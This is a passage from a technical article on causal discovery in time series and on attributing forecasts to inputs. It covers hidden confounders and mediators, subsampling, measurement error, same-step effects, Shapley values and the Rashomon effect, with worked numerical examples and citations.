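river(t) = rain(t−1) + melt(t−1) + noise

flood(t) = river(t−1) + melt(t−2) + other influences

The path rain → river ← melt → flood is an inducing path, because the river is a collider on it and also causes flooding. Let the snowmelt be white noise with a variance of 1, unrelated to the rain, and let the noise in the river have a variance of 0.25. The best estimate of the snowmelt is 0.8 times the part of the river level that the rain does not explain. Substituting this into the second equation gives:

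forecast of flood(t) = 1.8·river(t−1) − 0.8·rain(t−2)

Raising the rain input by one unit lowers the forecast by 0.8, because at a given river level more rain implies less snowmelt. In the real system, an extra unit of rain raises the flood by one unit through the river. The forecaster therefore has a false direct arrow from rain to flood, with the opposite sign to rain's total effect. The independence test does not catch this arrow, because rain and flooding are also related when considered alone.

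Cheng and colleagues consider inducing paths rare. In random graphs with 40 to 80 variables and four hidden ones, they counted between two and ten per hundred graphs. Those graphs may not represent real systems well, because a hidden season or business cycle can affect many variables at once.

Some methods for finding the causes of one target series allow for hidden common causes but require restrictions on how the series connect. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series* (2020) gives one such method.

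### Hidden causes that affect only the target

Cheng and colleagues claim that clamping effects cannot be read causally when there are standalone causes, because the model then lacks complete information about the mechanism. If this were right, almost no forecaster's clamping effects could be read causally, since nearly every real outcome has some unrecorded causes.

They offer no theorem for the claim, and it conflicts with other results. The definition in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* requires a hidden common cause to influence two recorded variables, and a standalone cause influences only one. *Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (2021) treats the unexplained part of an effect as noise, and says this noise is independent of the cause as long as the two have no common cause. The noise m in system B could consist entirely of standalone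 causes, and both the arrow from X to Y and the 0.8 would still be correct.

The structure of the graph also implies that a standalone cause cannot create a false arrow. A non-cause can carry information about U only if some path connects the two without passing through Y, and no such path exists when U is a standalone cause.

The evidence for the claim comes from a simulation in which the clamping effects recovered, on average, 80% to 86% of the true direct causes when there were two standalone causes and 69% to 74% when there were six. The models' accuracy also fell, from 77–81% to 63–68%. The recovery score appears to count only the true causes found, so its decline reflects more missed causes, not more false ones. The most likely reason is that each simulated dataset had 10,000 rows, and weak causes are harder to detect when more of the outcome is noise. If the noise variance in system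 B were ten times as large, estimating the coefficient of 0.8 to the same precision would take ten times as much data, but the coefficient would not change.

In time series, however, there is a version of the claim that does hold. Suppose that the standalone cause persists:

Y(t) = X(t−1) + U(t−1)

U(t) = 0.9·U(t−1) + noise

If X is white noise and independent of U, then U is unrelated to every other series. But it affects both Y(t−1) and Y(t), and the forecaster receives Y(t−1) as an input. Subtracting X(t−2) from Y(t−1) gives U(t−2) exactly, so the best forecast is:

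forecast of Y(t) = X(t−1) + 0.9·Y(t−1) − 0.9·X(t−2)

The first term is correct. The other two match no arrows in the system graph, because Y does not affect itself and X affects Y only at a lag of one step. A graph drawn from these terms with one node per series would correctly show X as a cause of Y, but it would also show Y as a cause of itself. An unrecorded cause that affects only the target is harmless if it takes a fresh, independent value at every step. If it persists, it is a hidden common cause of the target's values at different times and can distort the estimated lags and effect sizes.

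### Hidden mediators

A hidden variable can also lie on the causal path between two recorded variables. Elvira contrasts the breathing example with the chain x₁ → x₂ → x₃ → x₄ → x₅, where x₃ is unrecorded. In both examples, the predictive graph has an arrow that the system graph lacks. Changing the heart rate does not change blood pressure, but changing x₂ does change x₄, so the arrow from x₂ to x₄ is wrong only in showing the effect as direct.

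For the chain, Elvira simulated 50,000 time steps in which each variable affected the next with a coefficient of 0.6, and added noise to the readings. A Granger analysis of the four recorded series found the two direct links between recorded neighbours, x₁ → x₂ and x₄ → x₅, but also three that do not exist. More data made the extra link from x₂ to x₄ look more certain. Its F-statistic, which measures the evidence against a coefficient of zero, rose from 19.1 with 2,000 steps to 799.8 with 50,000.

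Elvira attributes all three extra links to the hidden mediator, which seems only partly right. With exact readings, leaving out x₃ would add only the link from x₂ to x₄, because x₂ and x₄ would screen off everything further up the chain. Noise in the readings must have contributed to the other two.

With exact readings, the forecaster would also get the size of this effect right. Raising x₂ by one unit in the real system raises x₄ by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 two steps later, and clamping the corresponding input moves the forecast by the same 0.36. So for someone deciding whether to act on x₂, a hidden mediator is much less misleading than a hidden common cause. The mediator matters more if something else interferes with it. If a valve or a drug blocked x₃, x₂ would stop affecting x₄, and no one could predict this from the recorded graph.

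Causal sufficiency, as usually defined, requires a record of every common cause but not of every mediator. Elvira sets a stricter condition for reading a system's graph causally, requiring the model to include all causally relevant processes, including mediators. This stricter condition is appropriate if arrows are meant to show the physical steps of a mechanism, but causal sufficiency is enough if they only have to show direct effects relative to the recorded variables.

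A forecaster's dependencies do not show whether a hidden variable is a common cause of X and Y or an intermediate step between them. If Z reached Y one step later in system A, the best forecast would be 0.8·X(t−2). A chain X → M → Y with M hidden and suitable noise would give the same records and the same forecast. Someone who knows that Y's dependence on X is indirect therefore does not know whether changing X would change Y.

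Hidden common causes can exist even when every relevant variable is recorded. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) notes that this can happen when measurements are too far apart in time, because the variables' values between measurements are unrecorded.

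## Sampling intervals, measurement error and effects within one time step

A forecaster uses only the recorded values of each variable. Those values can miss the moments when a cause acted, contain instrument error, or give a cause and its effect the same time stamp. Any of these problems can make the predictive graph differ from the system graph, even when the data include every relevant variable.

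### Slow sampling

Let X be white noise that affects Y through M, with independent noise in each equation:

M(t) = 0.8·X(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = 0.7·M(t−1) + noise

Suppose we record only every second step. M(t) depends on X(t−1), which is not recorded, and the last recorded value, X(t−2), carries no information about X(t−1). The predictive graph therefore loses the arrow from X to M and, for the same reason, the arrow from M to Y. It gains an arrow from X to Y, because substituting the first equation into the second gives Y(t) = 0.56·X(t−2) + noise.

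| Steps recorded | Arrows in the predictive graph |
|---|---|
| Every step | X → M (0.8), M → Y (0.7) |
| Every second step | X → Y (0.56) |
| Every third step | None |

The new arrow gives the correct effect of changing X but the wrong mechanism, as an arrow that skips a hidden mediator does. Here, though, M is recorded, and the graph makes it appear to have no effect on Y, although raising M by one unit raises Y by 0.7 one step later. Even an experiment could miss this effect if it changed and measured variables only at recorded steps, because changing M at a recorded step changes Y only at the next step, which is unrecorded.

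The general rule uses a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the effect of series j on series i one step later. The system is x(t) = A·x(t−1) + e(t), and applying this equation twice gives:

x(t) = A²·x(t−2) + A·e(t−1) + e(t)

Recording every second step therefore squares the coefficient matrix A. *Discovering Temporal Causal Relations from Subsampled Data* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proved that the coefficient matrix of a VAR fitted to every k-th step converges to A^k as the data grow. More data at the same sampling interval makes the estimate more precise, but it remains an estimate of A^k rather than A.

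*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives the matching rule for graphs. If the records keep every u-th step, the graph of the recorded data has an arrow wherever the true graph has a path of exactly u arrows. Two variables also become correlated within a recorded step if a common cause, the same number of arrows from each, acted between recordings. In a long chain where each variable affects the next, recording every second step produces arrows that each skip one variable. *Quantifying the Multi-Scale Performance of Network Inference Algorithms* (2014) points out that such a graph gets the worst possible score for direct links, although every ancestor it shows is a true ancestor.

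Real effects can also cancel. One of Gong and colleagues' examples has two series that affect each other:

X(t) = 0.6·X(t−1) + 0.6·Y(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = 0.6·X(t−1) − 0.6·Y(t−1) + noise

The square of this matrix has 0.72 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so if the series are sampled at every second step, each appears to depend only on its own past. If the noise terms are normal with equal variances, two unconnected series, each with a coefficient of about 0.85 (the square root of 0.72) on its own past, would give statistically identical records, and no analysis of those records could distinguish the two systems.

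The rule that every arrow follows a real route holds for systems in which all effects take one step. With longer delays, slow sampling can turn a recorded variable into a hidden common cause. Suppose the weather station logs the pressure, the barometer and the storms every second hour, and storms follow the pressure by three hours instead of two. The barometer reading at 10:00 and the storm value at 12:00 then both depend on the pressure at 9:00, which the station did not log. Pressure in this example is unrelated from hour to hour, so the logged pressures do not help, and the best forecast is again 0.8 times the barometer reading. The false arrow from barometer to storm is as strong as it would be if the station logged no pressures at all.

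### Detecting and correcting slow sampling

An analyst cannot detect the problem from the slowly sampled records of X, M and Y alone, because their forecast errors are uncorrelated and the series behave exactly as they would if X acted directly on Y. Detecting it requires knowledge of how fast the mechanism works or a stretch of data recorded at a higher rate.

Comparing several sampling intervals can also help distinguish direct links from indirect routes. For linear continuous-time systems, Elvira shows that an indirect route of two links adds an arrow at any sampling interval. When the interval is short, a direct link's coefficient is roughly proportional to the interval, and a two-link route's coefficient is roughly proportional to the interval's square. Halving the interval would therefore roughly halve the direct link's coefficient and quarter that of the two-link route.

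Faster sampling does not always improve the inferred causal graph, because a forecaster's window covers a fixed number of steps and therefore less time when the steps are shorter. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing*, simulated an effect with a delay of about 50 samples. Linear Granger tests could not reliably detect it with a window of fewer than 50 samples. A five-step window worked best when they kept between every tenth and every fiftieth sample, which brought the delay within five steps. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, found that Granger causality decays exponentially once the sampling interval exceeds the causal delay, and that it is hard to detect at certain intervals. Butler and colleagues note that causal inference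 does not yet have an established minimum sampling rate like the one signal processing has for reconstructing a signal.

If faster records are unavailable, an analyst can search for every system graph that could have produced the graph estimated from the slow records. For the X, M and Y example, Hyttinen and colleagues' rules leave only X → M → Y, provided the analyst knows that the records skip every second step and that all effects take one step. But Hyttinen and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Danks and Plis that the true graph is generally underdetermined, even with unlimited data and a known sampling rate. The search is also computationally hard, although Hyttinen and colleagues' method handled sparse graphs of up to 65 variables within an hour.

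Another remedy relies on noise that is not normally distributed. Gong and colleagues proved that if the noise distributions also differ between series and meet some technical conditions, the slow records determine A except for some signs. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (2023) describes a method that does not assume linear effects. In simulations that kept every second to every fifth step, it produced fewer false arrows than methods that ignore the gaps, but it became slightly less accurate as the gaps grew.

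Reiter (2026), in *P-stationary structural equation modeling*, cites a proof that almost every VAR can be recovered from variances and covariances alone, even when only one series is recorded at every time step. In the example, suppose X is recorded at every step, and M and Y at every second step. The records now show that X raises M by 0.8 after one step and Y by 0.56 after two. If X affects Y only through M, dividing 0.56 by 0.8 gives the effect of M on Y, which is 0.7. Reiter extends this instrumental-variable reasoning to many patterns of missing records, including some in which no series is complete.

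Randomly missing records cause less trouble than regular gaps. If each step has an independent 60% chance of being recorded, both steps are recorded in 36% of adjacent pairs, and those pairs show the one-step effects directly. *ITSY* (2026) presents a method for irregular series and treats fixed-interval sampling as a special case with its own difficulties. It tests the method on data with less than half of the values missing at random.

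### Totals and averages

Many economic series record totals or averages over a period rather than values at a single moment. If the station in the first example added up X and M over every two steps, a regression of M's total on the current and previous totals of X would give each a coefficient of 0.4, so half of a purely lagged effect would seem to happen within the period. With totals over 30 steps, the coefficients would be 0.77 for the current period and 0.03 for the previous one.

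Gong, Zhang and colleagues show in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series* that, as the aggregation period grows, lagged effects turn entirely into same-step effects in the limit. They give daily stock returns as an example, since stocks affect one another much faster than once a day. A forecaster that uses only past periods would find almost none of these effects, however many days of data it had.

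Totals preserve some information that snapshots lose. A series that multiplies its last value by 0.8 and one that multiplies it by −0.8 both have a coefficient of 0.64 when sampled every second step. *Parameter Identification and Inference in Discretely Sampled or Temporally Aggregated Autoregressions* (Mlikota, 2026) shows that the two cannot be distinguished from snapshots taken an even number of steps apart, but can be distinguished from two-step totals.

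### Noise in the record of a cause

Measurement error can create an arrow that points backwards. Suppose that X persists from step to step and determines Y exactly, but that the instrument recording X adds noise:

X(t) = 0.9·X(t−1) + e(t)

Y(t) = X(t−1)

recorded X(t) = X(t) + instrument noise

Let X and the instrument noise each have a variance of 1. To forecast X, the forecaster needs to know the latest true value, X(t−1), but it has only a noisy reading. Y(t−1) is an exact copy of X(t−2), and because X persists, this is useful evidence about X(t−1). The best forecast is:

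forecast of recorded X(t) = 0.68·Y(t−1) + 0.14·recorded X(t−1)

The error variance is 1.32, compared with 1.44 for the best forecast from the whole recorded history of X alone. So Y Granger-causes the recorded X, although changing Y would not affect X. The true arrow, from X to Y, is still present, but the latest reading of X has a weight of only 0.16 in the best forecast of Y(t). Even after both series are standardised to a variance of 1, the false arrow, from Y to X, has about twice the weight of the true one (0.48 against 0.23). Keeping only the stronger arrow would therefore select the wrong one, as in Geiger and colleagues' example.

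*Mitigating the effects of measurement noise on Granger causality* (Nalatore, Rangarajan and Ding, 2007) derived the general result for two series with one-way influence. Only noise in the record of the driving series can create the reversed arrow, and the arrow gets stronger as the driver becomes more persistent or its record noisier. Noise and persistence are both needed in the example. With an exact record of X, the forecaster would already have X(t−1), and Y would add nothing. If X did not persist, an old value would not help forecast a new one. In one of the paper's simulations, where the noise variance was about 1.2 times that of the driver, the analysis showed influence only in the wrong direction.

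More data cannot remove the reversed arrow, because the two error variances describe the best possible forecasts, but it can change which errors an analyst sees. Elvira also simulated the five-variable chain from the previous section with noisy records of every variable. With 500 time steps and the highest noise level, a Granger analysis found only 38% of the true arrows but reported few false ones. In a related simulation with 200,000 steps, the VAR fitted to a system with nine true coefficients had 50 coefficients. Short noisy records therefore tend to hide true arrows, while long ones make false arrows detectable as well.

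Measurement error may be detectable in the series itself. In the example, the recorded X has a correlation of 0.45 with its value one step earlier and 0.41 with its value two steps earlier. If there were no measurement error and each value depended only on the one before it, the two-step correlation would be 0.45², or about 0.20. A correlation that drops sharply at the first step and then declines slowly suggests measurement error, though a process with a longer memory could produce the same pattern. A second instrument gives better evidence, because any disagreement between the two readings must come from error.

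*Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) discusses another check, which compares the Granger results with those from the same series run backwards. Earlier work had shown that this protects against false findings when noisy signals are correlated but do not interact. It had not settled whether the check also works in cases like this one, where X does affect Y.

The main remedy is a state-space model, which describes the true series and the measurement process in separate equations. Nalatore and colleagues alternated between estimating the clean series and re-estimating the coefficients, which restored the correct directions in their simulations. Elvira's state-space method found every true arrow at all noise levels, but at the highest level only 31% of the arrows it reported were true. State-space models also need correct assumptions about the noise. Ordinary methods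 do not attempt this correction. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven well-known methods for finding causal graphs in time series and lists none as designed for measurement error.

### A noisy record of a common cause

Recording a common cause removes the false arrow between its effects only if the record is exact. Suppose the barometer station again keeps hourly logs and storms follow pressure changes by two hours, but the pressure log is now noisy. The barometer's noise variance is still 0.25. The log and the barometer are then two imperfect measurements of the same pressure, and the best storm forecast combines them, weighting each by its accuracy.

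| Noise variance of the pressure log | Weight on the pressure log | Weight on the barometer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| No pressure log | – | 0.80 |

When the two instruments are equally accurate, the forecaster depends on them equally, and the model graph doesn't show that one of them records the cause. When the pressure log is poor, the barometer gets four times the weight. An analyst who has "controlled for pressure" may therefore have removed only a small part of the confounding. *The Sensitivity of Trivariate Granger Causality to Test Criteria and Data Errors* (2019) examines how often Granger tests on three variables report false links or miss true ones under various combinations of noise.

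A longer log would not change these weights. If adding a second, independent pressure log lowered the barometer's weight, that would suggest the first log was noisy. An analyst who knew the log's noise variance from calibration could correct for the noise.

### Effects within one time step

Suppose that X acts on Y at the same instant:

Y(t) = X(t) + noise

Suppose Y equals X plus noise within the same time step, with X and the noise drawn independently at every step, each with a variance of 1. A forecaster that uses only past values shows no arrow between X and Y. If it can also use values from the same step, as the masking rule of *Causal-INSIGHT* allows, each variable predicts the other. The best prediction of Y is X, and the best prediction of X is 0.5·Y.

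The larger coefficient points in the causal direction here, but this depends on the units. Recording Y in units four times as large would change the coefficients to 0.25 and 2. Standardising both variables always makes the two coefficients equal to the correlation between X and Y, which is 0.71 here, so their size cannot show the causal direction.

Some methods for finding causal graphs may have relied on units without their users noticing. Yi and colleagues describe earlier work on data without time order, in which several methods became much less accurate after standardisation. The methods had used the fact that variances in the simulated data tended to grow along the causal order, as they do from X to Y here. The time-series results are less simple, and one method that Yi and colleagues tested, NTS-NOTEARS, did poorly on the raw data and well after standardisation.

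Suppose X(t) has a variance of 1 and Y(t) = X(t) + noise, with a noise variance of 1. If X and the noise are normally distributed, more data cannot show whether X affects Y or Y affects X. A system in which Y has a variance of 2 and X(t) = 0.5·Y(t) + noise, with a noise variance of 0.5, produces records with exactly the same distribution. Intervening on the system would distinguish the two, because setting X changes Y only in the first.

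Same-step effects also alter the lagged arrows of a forecaster that uses only the past. Suppose W(t−1) affects X(t), which affects Y(t) within the same step. The forecaster cannot use X(t), so it will depend on W to forecast Y. Wang and colleagues treat variables with same-step effects as hidden confounders because these variables introduce false arrows. But if all the variables are recorded and the noise terms are independent, X is more like a hidden mediator, because W does affect Y through X. Wang and colleagues suggest adding all possible same-step links to the extracted graph and passing it to PCMCI+, which uses conditional independence tests to remove and orient links.

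Lagged variables can help determine the direction of an effect between X and Y within one time step. If a lagged variable W is known to act directly only on X, W will help to predict Y when X affects Y, but not when Y affects X.

Non-normal noise can also reveal the direction, by leaving an independent remainder only in the true direction. Suppose that Y is X plus noise, and that X and the noise are both uniform between −1 and 1. Subtracting X from Y leaves the noise, which is independent of X. Subtracting 0.5·Y from X leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it. When Y is 2, X must be 1 and the remainder is zero, but when Y is 0, the remainder can be anything from −1 to 1.

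Other kinds of irregularity can also make the graph identifiable. *Flow based approach for Dynamic Temporal Causal models* (2025) proves this even for normal noise, if the effects are nonlinear and the size of the noise varies with the causes in suitable ways. *Causal Discovery and Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments with State-Space Models* (2019) proves a similar result for linear effects whose strength changes over time, provided that the same-step effects form no loops.

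The right remedy depends on why the variables are related within a step. Butler and colleagues note that same-step effects are often artefacts of slow sampling, in which case faster records would show the true order. If the data are averages over long periods, Gong and colleagues show in their work on aggregation that the method based on non-normal noise can recover the directions, as long as there are no feedback loops between variables. If the data are widely spaced snapshots, their earlier paper proves that adding same-step effects to a VAR gives a model that does not fit, because the forecast errors mix more independent noise terms than the model allows. For example, if Z acts on both X and Y one step later and the records keep every second step, X and Y will be correlated within a step although neither affects the other. A method that must explain this correlation with an arrow between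 X and Y will be wrong whichever way the arrow points.

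## What it means for a trained model to depend on an input

A model graph shows which inputs one trained forecaster's outputs depend on, but "depend" can mean several things, and the choice of meaning can add or remove arrows.

### A feature and the number that stands for it

A barometer reading is both the position of a needle and a number in the forecasting model's input. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) write X̃ for the true feature and X for the number the algorithm receives. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can enter any number without moving the needle.

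The causal structure of the program is much simpler than that of the weather. The program computes its output from its inputs, so the inputs are causes and the output is their effect. An analyst who changes one input can see and control all the others, which rules out hidden common causes. Janzing and colleagues point out that intervening on a model requires no other causal knowledge. The analyst doesn't need to know how the real features affect one another, and the predicted quantity may even be a cause of the features. Clamping the barometer input therefore correctly shows how the forecaster depends on it, whether or not barometers cause storms. For the same reason, clamping cannot distinguish two real systems with identical records.

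*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, for AI models in general, between a model's causal structure and the world's.

### Credit for an input that the model ignores

To measure how much one input contributes to an output, an analyst has to decide what values the other inputs should take. Many methods use Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between one output and the average output. The calculation starts with no inputs known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the expected output over all possible orders.

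Calculating Shapley values requires the model's expected output when only some inputs are known. Conditional Shapley values average the output over the cases where the known inputs had their current values. Marginal Shapley values instead draw the unknown inputs from the whole dataset, regardless of the known inputs' values.

Janzing and colleagues compare the two on the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, whose output doesn't depend on x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and they are 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so the average output is 0.5. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this difference is what has to be divided between the inputs.

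| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, x₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

In the conditional column, x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, so adding x₂ first raises the expected output by 0.5. Adding it second changes nothing, so its average contribution is 0.25. This is half of the credit, even though replacing x₂ with any other number would not change the model's output.

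Janzing and colleagues prefer marginal values because they correspond to intervening on the model. The marginal expectation is the model's average output when an analyst sets the known inputs and lets the others vary as they usually do. They write this with the do-operator, but they intervene on the program. The theory behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, defined these values conditionally, while the software used marginal expectations as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was itself the right quantity and warned against attempts to "improve" it.

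They also tested linear models and found smaller errors for marginal values than for conditional ones. These results add little to the argument, because they measured error against each input's weight times its distance from its average. That standard assumes that an unused input contributes nothing, which is the point in dispute.

The same thing happens at a weather station that logs both the pressure and the barometer. The best storm forecast equals the pressure two hours earlier and ignores the barometer. When both inputs are 1, marginal values give all the credit to the pressure. In the conditional calculation, a barometer reading of 1 on its own raises the expected forecast to 0.8, so the barometer gets 0.4 and the pressure 0.6. An analyst who drew a graph from the conditional values would restore the arrow from barometer to storm that logging the pressure had removed.

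### The case for conditional values

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values for explaining a particular model and conditional values for learning about the process behind the data.

Their example of the first purpose is a bank that refuses a loan. They trained a model on records from a lending website to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because conditional values give some credit to features that barely affect the model. The experiment tested only interventions on the model. A real applicant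 who changed one feature might change others too, and might lower the predicted risk without becoming more likely to repay.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking them by marginal values. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and some of the dropped genes were true causes. Conditional values gave these genes some credit because they were correlated with genes the lasso kept.

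This helps a biologist choose which genes to test next. But conditional values spread credit among correlated genes, so genes that merely correlate with a cause also receive some. The simulation also had no hidden common causes of the genes and the response. Chen and colleagues got similar results by fitting an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated inputs during training, and then using marginal values. That took seconds, while one step of the conditional calculation took six hours.

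Conditional values can also give credit to a variable that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, body mass index received credit because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest using such credit to check whether a model draws indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out. That use is reasonable, but the credit measures the information the output carries about body mass index. It doesn't mean that body mass index affects the output, and a model graph should have no arrow for it.

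### Inputs that never occur together

Marginal values also have a drawback, because they require the model's output for inputs that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 in the example with two equal inputs. This is harmless when the formula ignores x₂, but other models can behave strangely on such inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explains that if a few hidden variables generate many inputs, the inputs must satisfy constraints, and combining values from different occasions usually breaks them. Forecasting models are especially prone to this problem because neighbouring values in a series constrain each other. An outdoor temperature log, for example, rarely goes from 5°C to 25°C and back within two hours.

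*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes a definition of dependence that excludes such combinations. Its model dependency graph has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the two are statistically dependent given all the other inputs, under the distribution of inputs the forecaster receives in use. An explanation is DAG-faithful if the graph it implies encodes the same conditional independences as the model dependency graph. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows with no loops.) DAG-faithfulness is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption in causal discovery, which concerns the data rather than an explanation of a model.

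The paper reduces DAG-faithfulness to two conditions on the scores that a method gives to inputs:

- On-manifold evaluation: the scores depend only on the model's behaviour on the support of the data, the set of input combinations that the real process can produce. Two models that agree there must get the same scores.
- Conditional separation: an input scores zero if it is independent of the forecast given the remaining inputs.

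Conditional Shapley values fail the second condition, since they give the barometer 0.4 in a forecaster that ignores it. To illustrate both conditions, the paper uses three toy forecasters of a single series, with an older value x₁ and the latest value x₂ as inputs:

f₁ = β·x₂

f₂ = β·x₂ + γ·x₁

f₃ = β·x₂ + γ·(x₂ − δ·x₁)

For f₁ and f₂, the latest value is δ times the older one plus fresh noise. For f₃ there is no noise, so x₂ = δ·x₁ and the bracket is always zero, so f₃ gives the same forecast as f₁ on every input this process can produce.

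Suppose, for example, that all three constants are 0.5 and the series for f₃ is the water level in a tank that loses half its water every hour. If the last two levels were 2 and then 1, f₁ and f₃ both correctly forecast 0.5. Whether each forecaster depends on the older level varies with what "depends" means.

| Meaning of "the forecast depends on x₁" | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is correlated with x₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
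| Changing x₁ alone can change the forecast, for some numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing x₁ alone can change the forecast, within the support of the data | No | Yes | No |

Correlation is too broad for a model graph for the same reason that conditional credit is. The other two meanings give the same answer for f₁ and f₂ but different answers for f₃.

One argument that f₃ does not depend on x₁ is that no data from the tank could reveal γ. A γ of 0.5 and a γ of −500 give identical forecasts, so the value is an accident of training. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model's behaviour on inputs far from its training data as "extrapolation, not interpretation". *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) points out that a model could match the true function on all real data and still have very different Shapley values. It also describes how researchers deliberately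 exploited this gap. They took models that based their predictions entirely on sensitive features such as race, and changed the outputs only for unrealistic inputs. Shapley values then attributed none of the predictions to the sensitive features, although the models still relied on them for every realistic input.

On the other hand, the program does compute f₃ from x₁, and forecasters in use do receive unusual inputs, because sensors fail and people intervene. Suppose someone refills the tank, so that the last two levels are 2 and 4. The correct forecast is 2, which f₁ gives, but f₃ gives 3.5. A system intervention on one variable breaks the relationship between the levels that made f₁ and f₃ give the same forecasts. Predicting how a forecaster will perform after an intervention therefore requires telling the two functions apart, but the on-manifold condition requires the same scores for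 both.

The paper's definition also removes too many arrows. If x₂ is always half of x₁, neither adds information once the other is given. By the definition, neither level then has an arrow to the forecast, even though the forecast changes whenever the levels do. The paper nevertheless draws an arrow from x₂ and none from x₁. On the support of the data, 0.5·x₂ and 0.25·x₁ are the same function, so the data justify at most a dependence on the two levels jointly.

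The definition conditions on the other forecasts as well as the other inputs, which causes a similar problem when a model makes several forecasts. If a model outputs 0.5·x for the next hour and 0.25·x for the hour after that, each forecast determines the other, so x has no arrow to either. The conditional separation rule avoids this by conditioning only on inputs.

Exact ties are unusual outside derived series, such as a total recorded alongside its parts. Near ties are much more common, and they make a yes-or-no answer unstable. Suppose the tank drains slightly unevenly, so that x₂ differs from half of x₁ by normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Every combination of levels is now possible, and f₃ gains an arrow from x₁ under either of the stricter meanings. But the extra term adds only 0.000025 to the expected squared error, too little to detect with a realistic amount of training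 data. The slope of f₃ with respect to x₁ is −0.25 however small the noise is.

The most useful answer therefore gives the size of the effect and the range of inputs it applies to, because an arrow from x₁ to f₃ is ambiguous without a range. Over the levels that the tank normally produces, x₁ makes almost no separate difference to f₃, but over arbitrary pairs of levels its effect is half as large as the correct effect of x₂.

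### Equally accurate forecasters with different graphs

When inputs are redundant, many model graphs can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a weather station's pressure gauge feeds two loggers, A and B, which always record the same number. The best storm forecast equals the pressure, so any weights on A and B that sum to 1 give the same forecast, with an error variance of 0.25. The choice of weights affects the forecast only if the loggers stop agreeing.

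| Weight on A | Weight on B | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | Error variance if B fails and records 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 5 | 3 | 1.25 |

The data don't determine how the weight is split between the two loggers, so the split depends on the training method. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights, so it splits the weight evenly and gives a graph with two arrows. Lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is the same for every split without negative weights. Its result therefore depends on details of the algorithm, which may keep one logger and drop the other, giving a graph with one arrow. (Both penalties also shrink the total weight slightly below 1.) Neither graph is more accurate about the atmosphere, since both loggers record the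 same pressure.

The inputs don't have to be identical. Let x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99 between them, and let the target be x₁ plus independent noise with variance 1. A forecaster that uses only x₁ has an error variance of 1, and one that uses only x₂ has 1.02. With independent errors, it would take about 800 test forecasts for this difference to reach twice its standard error. Successive values of a smooth series can be this strongly correlated, so the lag on an arrow can be even more arbitrary than the choice of series.

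Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) used this set to define model class reliance. They first defined model reliance, which measures how much one model relies on a variable. Model class reliance is the range of that measure over the whole set.

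The range for logger A includes zero because an accurate forecaster can use B instead. If the range for an input is entirely above zero, every accurate model of that type uses the input. Such a range is better evidence about the predictive graph than an arrow in a single model graph. It isn't evidence of causation, since every accurate forecaster at a station with no pressure log would use the barometer.

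### Differences between forecasters in practice

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured how much accurate models differ in forecasting the next-day volatility of large US stocks. They combined four neural network architectures with three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, and trained each combination 13 times. On 564,795 held-out observations, statistical tests detected no difference in average error within 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations. Failing to detect a difference does not show that the errors were equal. In a test for equality within 0.005, on a measure where most combinations scored about 0.58, 31 pairs passed.

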